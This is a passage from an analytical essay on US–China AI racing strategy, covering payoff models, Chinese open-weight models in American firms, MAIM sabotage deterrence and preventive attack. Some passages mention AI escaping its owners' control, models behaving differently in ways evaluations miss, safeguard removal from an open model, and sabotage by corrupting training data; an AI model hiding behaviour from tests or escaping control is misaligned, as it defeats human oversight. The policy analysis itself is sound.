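Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that being first would be enough. A country whose AI is at level 30 on some scale might dominate a rival at level 15, but not one at level 28. Followers can catch up by copying the leader's methods, training on its outputs or stealing its model. AI companies' security is generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would keep out the most capable states. Chinese models are currently only months behind.

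Those who think AI could give one country a decisive advantage reply that a small lead could grow very quickly once AI systems do most AI research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its systems, in which case no country would have the advantage. That risk is a good reason to fear a race, but it offers little reassurance about a rival's lead.

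In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. He points out that an attacker could never rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its command systems off the internet. If he is right, even a country with a large lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear power.

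### If racing makes the rival race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the disagreement as payoffs to one country. They lower the payoff for a race between the two countries because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone because they doubt the winner would dominate. They warn readers to rely on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values.

| Outcome for one country | Payoff according to supporters of racing | Payoff after the objections |
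|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the first column of payoffs, racing is better whatever the rival does. In the second, racing and restraint are equally good against a rival that holds back, but racing is still better against one that races. The objections alone therefore don't make restraint the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also need their claim that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race.

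Suppose we take the payoffs literally and assume a 90% chance that China races if the United States does. With the revised payoffs, restraint is better for the United States if it lowers the chance of China racing below 60%. With the payoffs that supporters of racing would use, restraint has to lower it below about 27%. A government that presumes China will race regardless puts the chance at 100% whether or not the United States races, and racing is then the better choice under both sets of payoffs.

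The result could change if a race might end in human extinction, because racing against a determined rival could then be worse than letting it win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race, because they think no government could be certain of that.

### Chinese models in American companies

Supporters of competition with China also apply the presumption to products already in use. In a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, Republican chairmen Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar warn about American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They compare these models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later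 had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

The committees' examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One of its assistants handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The committees found that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

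Garbarino and Moolenaar argue that a model carries the priorities and assumptions of its developers, who increasingly "answer to Beijing". Models from every country carry their developers' priorities and assumptions, so inferring harm requires evidence of what the developer or the Chinese government intends. Garbarino and Moolenaar have some. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have described combining cheap exports with lasting dependence on Chinese technology. These statements are evidence of a plan to win customers and political influence, but they do not show that anyone has altered a model to harm its users.

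The committees also found that Chinese models can behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is possible because researchers cannot yet read a model's hidden behaviour from its weights. But if a clean test result is not accepted as evidence of safety, no company can show that its model is safe, just as Iraq could not show that it had no weapons. The committees would have to say what kind of test they would accept. The classified annex to their report may contain stronger evidence, which outsiders cannot judge.

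Their most worrying evidence is about hacking. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks by itself. It was about as good at this as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. Within days in September and October, hackers also broke into several South Korean financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese-made tool and a DeepSeek model. These dangers are real, but Airbnb would not reduce them by giving up Qwen, because criminals could still download the other models. The evidence is a stronger reason to improve defences against hackers than to restrict customer service software.

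The comparison with Huawei also overstates the harm of recognizing a threat late. Garbarino and Moolenaar say replacing a model can take months, whereas replacing the network equipment took years. They are right that copies of a model are harder to trace than equipment, since companies can adapt and rename them. Their proposals to find out which models companies are running and to build American alternatives would be useful even if the Chinese models were harmless.

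### Threatening to disable a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks). They expect China to disable such a project before it succeeds, because China would be in danger whether the United States kept control of the system or lost it. They argue that if both governments understand this, neither will bid for dominance. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear deterrence.

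In their scheme, a state starts by spying on the rival's developers to learn what they are building. If it sees a bid for dominance, it covertly sabotages the project, for example by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. If that doesn't work, it can openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes come next, followed by attacks or threats against targets unrelated to AI. The rival should know this sequence in advance, so that it doesn't mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.

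Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already in this position, because large data centres are hard to protect. Building one underground can take three to five times as long as building it on the surface, and spies and hackers could still get in. In their view, a state should expect sabotage if any rival believes its project is an unacceptable risk. Sabotage therefore depends on rivals' threat assessments, even when those assessments are mistaken.

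A bid for AI dominance may look like a slightly larger version of last year's training run, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the United States could keep enlarging its projects a little at a time without ever giving China an obvious reason to act. Delaney also gives the counter-argument that vague limits can deter. Russian pilots don't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down, and that uncertainty makes them more careful.

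False alarms are a harder problem. Suppose that one in every hundred large AI projects is a bid for dominance, and that a state's spies recognise 90% of the real bids but also mistake 5% of ordinary projects for bids for dominance. Only about 15% of their alarms would be correct, so a state that acted on every alarm would sabotage more than five ordinary projects for each dangerous one. Frequent mistakes would also weaken deterrence, because a government gains less from restraint if its rival may attack its data centres anyway.

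Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how this could lead to nuclear war. In their scenario, one country hides its most advanced work, perhaps to protect it from sabotage. The other wrongly concludes that a particular data centre is training a decisive system and fires missiles at it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect missile strikes to become more tempting as companies improve their defences against hackers and saboteurs. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the unpredictability of training runs makes sabotage harder to detect, but a government whose run failed because of a software bug might also wrongly blame its rival.

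To reduce such mistakes, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They suggest inspections, possibly by AI systems that would examine a rival's code and report only whether the project complied. They call this idea speculative. They also reject a voluntary moratorium partly because nobody could verify it, yet their own scheme would be much safer with the same kind of verification. They can reply that the threat of sabotage gives governments a reason to allow inspections, and that spies can gather some of the necessary information in the meantime.

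Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps, with China as the saboteur. He puts the chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless at about 70%. If China does expect this, he gives it a 60% chance of delaying the American project by at least six months. If it causes that delay, he puts the chance that the United States would back down at 60%. Multiplying these gives about 25%. These are one researcher's estimates, but someone who thinks each step is more likely than not can still doubt that the scheme would work.

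### Preventive attack

A state might also attack without any established system of deterrence. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers how AGI could affect rivalry between the United States and China. Stokes said at an event that American agencies should begin assessing what intelligence would justify extreme measures against a Chinese AGI project, including strikes on data centres (South China Morning Post, quoted in Quick Luddite Notes' *Look who wants to start another war!*). Setting a standard of proof before a crisis makes sense, but discussing strikes publicly may lead China to hide its data centres, which would make good intelligence harder to get.

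Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that either country would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might fail to stop a project. It is also hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They still think a government might take the risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself, since the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

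Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, ask whether states might be tempted to go to war to secure AGI's advantages or deny them to a rival. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a reposted summary of work on the subject, uncertainty about AGI might make leaders feel strong pressure to act early, or discourage them from taking great risks over a danger they can't measure. The newsletter Import AI concludes from RAND's research that if belief in powerful AI makes preventive attack more likely, experts who explain the technology's importance to governments may increase the danger.

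Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND and Perry World House collection, also thinks stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. He suggests a country can make an attack on its AI projects less likely by protecting them, threatening to retaliate or reassuring its rival. Threats of retaliation are less useful against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know who did it.

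The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The two countries have since lived with each other's nuclear weapons for more than sixty years. A single case can't show that waiting is always safe, but people who called for an attack would have had to consider such a long peace very unlikely.

### The Manhattan Trap

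In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the main assumptions behind racing but argue that these assumptions support the opposite policy. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly want to survive.

Under those assumptions, China would have good reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. The United States could avoid this danger only if China didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project, or expected to win the race itself. But the assumptions imply that China would understand the stakes, and it would probably learn about the project because the work would need so many chips, so much power and so many well-known researchers. If China expected to win, the race would be close and the United States might lose.

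Even without a war, a system strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its own country if it escaped control. A race would leave less time to prevent that. If the system did obey its owners, they would be stronger than the courts, Congress and the army meant to restrain them. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries should prefer mutual restraint and that each would race only if it expected the other to, as in the trust game between two peaceful states.

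Someone who doubts that superintelligence would be decisive can reject this argument, but then loses the main reason to race. Katzke and Futerman have a harder time answering a leader who would risk disaster to gain dominance, because they assume that governments put survival first. Their argument also doesn't apply to every form of competition. They say the United States could try to keep a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

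### Would rivals cheat?

Hendrycks and colleagues object that armies want the capabilities a moratorium would ban, so each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. Katzke and Futerman reply that inspections don't have to be perfect, because the worse a race would be, the more uncertainty two governments should be willing to accept to avoid one. They make this point in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter version of their argument.

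This reply is convincing if the main danger is losing control of the AI, because a country that cheated would endanger itself too. It is less convincing if the main danger is conquest by the winner, because the country that kept its promise would suffer most from being deceived and would want much better inspections before it agreed.

Katzke and Futerman also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That might be true of a secret government laboratory, but companies build today's most capable models and sell them to the public. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic about arms control for AI. In the RAND and Perry World House collection, they suggest that leading states and companies form a kind of cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example through special hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts,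 but an army planning a surprise attack would have good reason to leave the watermark off.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want agreements to include penalties, such as severe economic sanctions, so that a country would lose more than it gained by cheating. They admit that few concrete proposals exist for making such penalties strong enough. Losing some trade would hardly deter a country that expected to dominate the world.

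### Would delay waste a lead?

Another objection is that the United States would give up an advantage it could use to make AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it for safety research and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that he seemed to assume that China would not attack first, and that Washington could then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its rules or overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. A lead of a few months would also leave little time for safety research.

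Supporters of racing add that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing development would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubled the speed of development, for example, researchers would have half as long to work with each generation of models before a more dangerous one replaced it.

Sarah Kreps makes a different case for speed in the same collection as Fearon and Mueller. She thinks the most dangerous period may be the one before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals have. A faster and more open race could make them safer by ending that uncertainty. Her argument depends on the race being open, but a government that presumes its rival is dangerous has a strong reason to keep its work secret. Miles Brundage, another contributor, expects competition to make companies and governments cut corners on safety and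 security.

### Slowing down at home, restricting China

The most prominent American proposals in 2026 to slow AI development came from a company that competes with Chinese developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He also worried that refusing to build AI would leave it to authoritarian powers.

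Amodei therefore wanted to slow China by other means. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that in his essay he also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chip-making equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. Under this plan, American companies would slow down to make AI safer, while China would be forced to. Beijing could easily see that as an attempt to keep China behind, and its response was hostile.

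The plan's two halves, a slowdown by American developers and restrictions on chips, depend on each other. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws for American developers that could include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. If Chinese developers didn't wait too, a single delay could use up most of the three-month lead that American models have by one measure. American companies also have stronger models they haven't released. The chip restrictions are meant to protect the lead during the slowdown.

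Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten China with throttling to encourage a mutual deal. The threat can work only if China believes that Washington will not carry it out if the two sides agree. If Washington intends to deny China chips either way, as Amodei recommends, it has little left to offer in exchange for restraint.

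### Preparing without racing

A government can also take the possibility of a decisive advance seriously without adopting any of the three policies. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the United States better able to withstand disruption and counter new AI weapons, whoever builds them. The strategy doesn't aim to win the race or slow it down, so it doesn't require a firm judgement about China's aims.

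Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds an economic argument. The first country to build advanced AI would receive its benefits over many years, and accidents and misuse would reduce them, so a country that adopted the technology later but managed it better could gain more overall. This argument is less reassuring if the first country could immediately disarm its rival. If it couldn't, better defences would protect the United States whether or not China was racing.

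### The race against a German bomb

The commission that called for an American AGI programme modelled its proposal on the Manhattan Project. The United States began atomic research on weak evidence that Germany was building a bomb, and the Alsos mission later found that the alarm was false. The comparison therefore supports starting research on weak evidence, but also spending on intelligence that could expose a false alarm.

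For most of the Manhattan Project, however, the United States was at war with Germany and didn't have to guess whether Germany was hostile. The Americans also worked in secret, so they didn't push Germany into racing. American leaders now announce their race with China publicly, which may persuade Beijing to compete. Despite the wartime secrecy, Soviet spies learned about the project, and the bomb that the United States built against Germany helped start a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union.

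Winning the race to build the atomic bomb did not bring lasting dominance either. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years but could not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin during that time. Supporters of racing can reply that superintelligence would be far more powerful than a few early atomic bombs, but then they can't use the bomb as evidence that the winner would dominate.

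An atomic bomb also had no ability to act against its makers, but the scientists worried that the first test might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept a risk of no more than three in a million, and calculations put the risk below that. Germany had surrendered by the time of the test. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a more than 10% risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind China.
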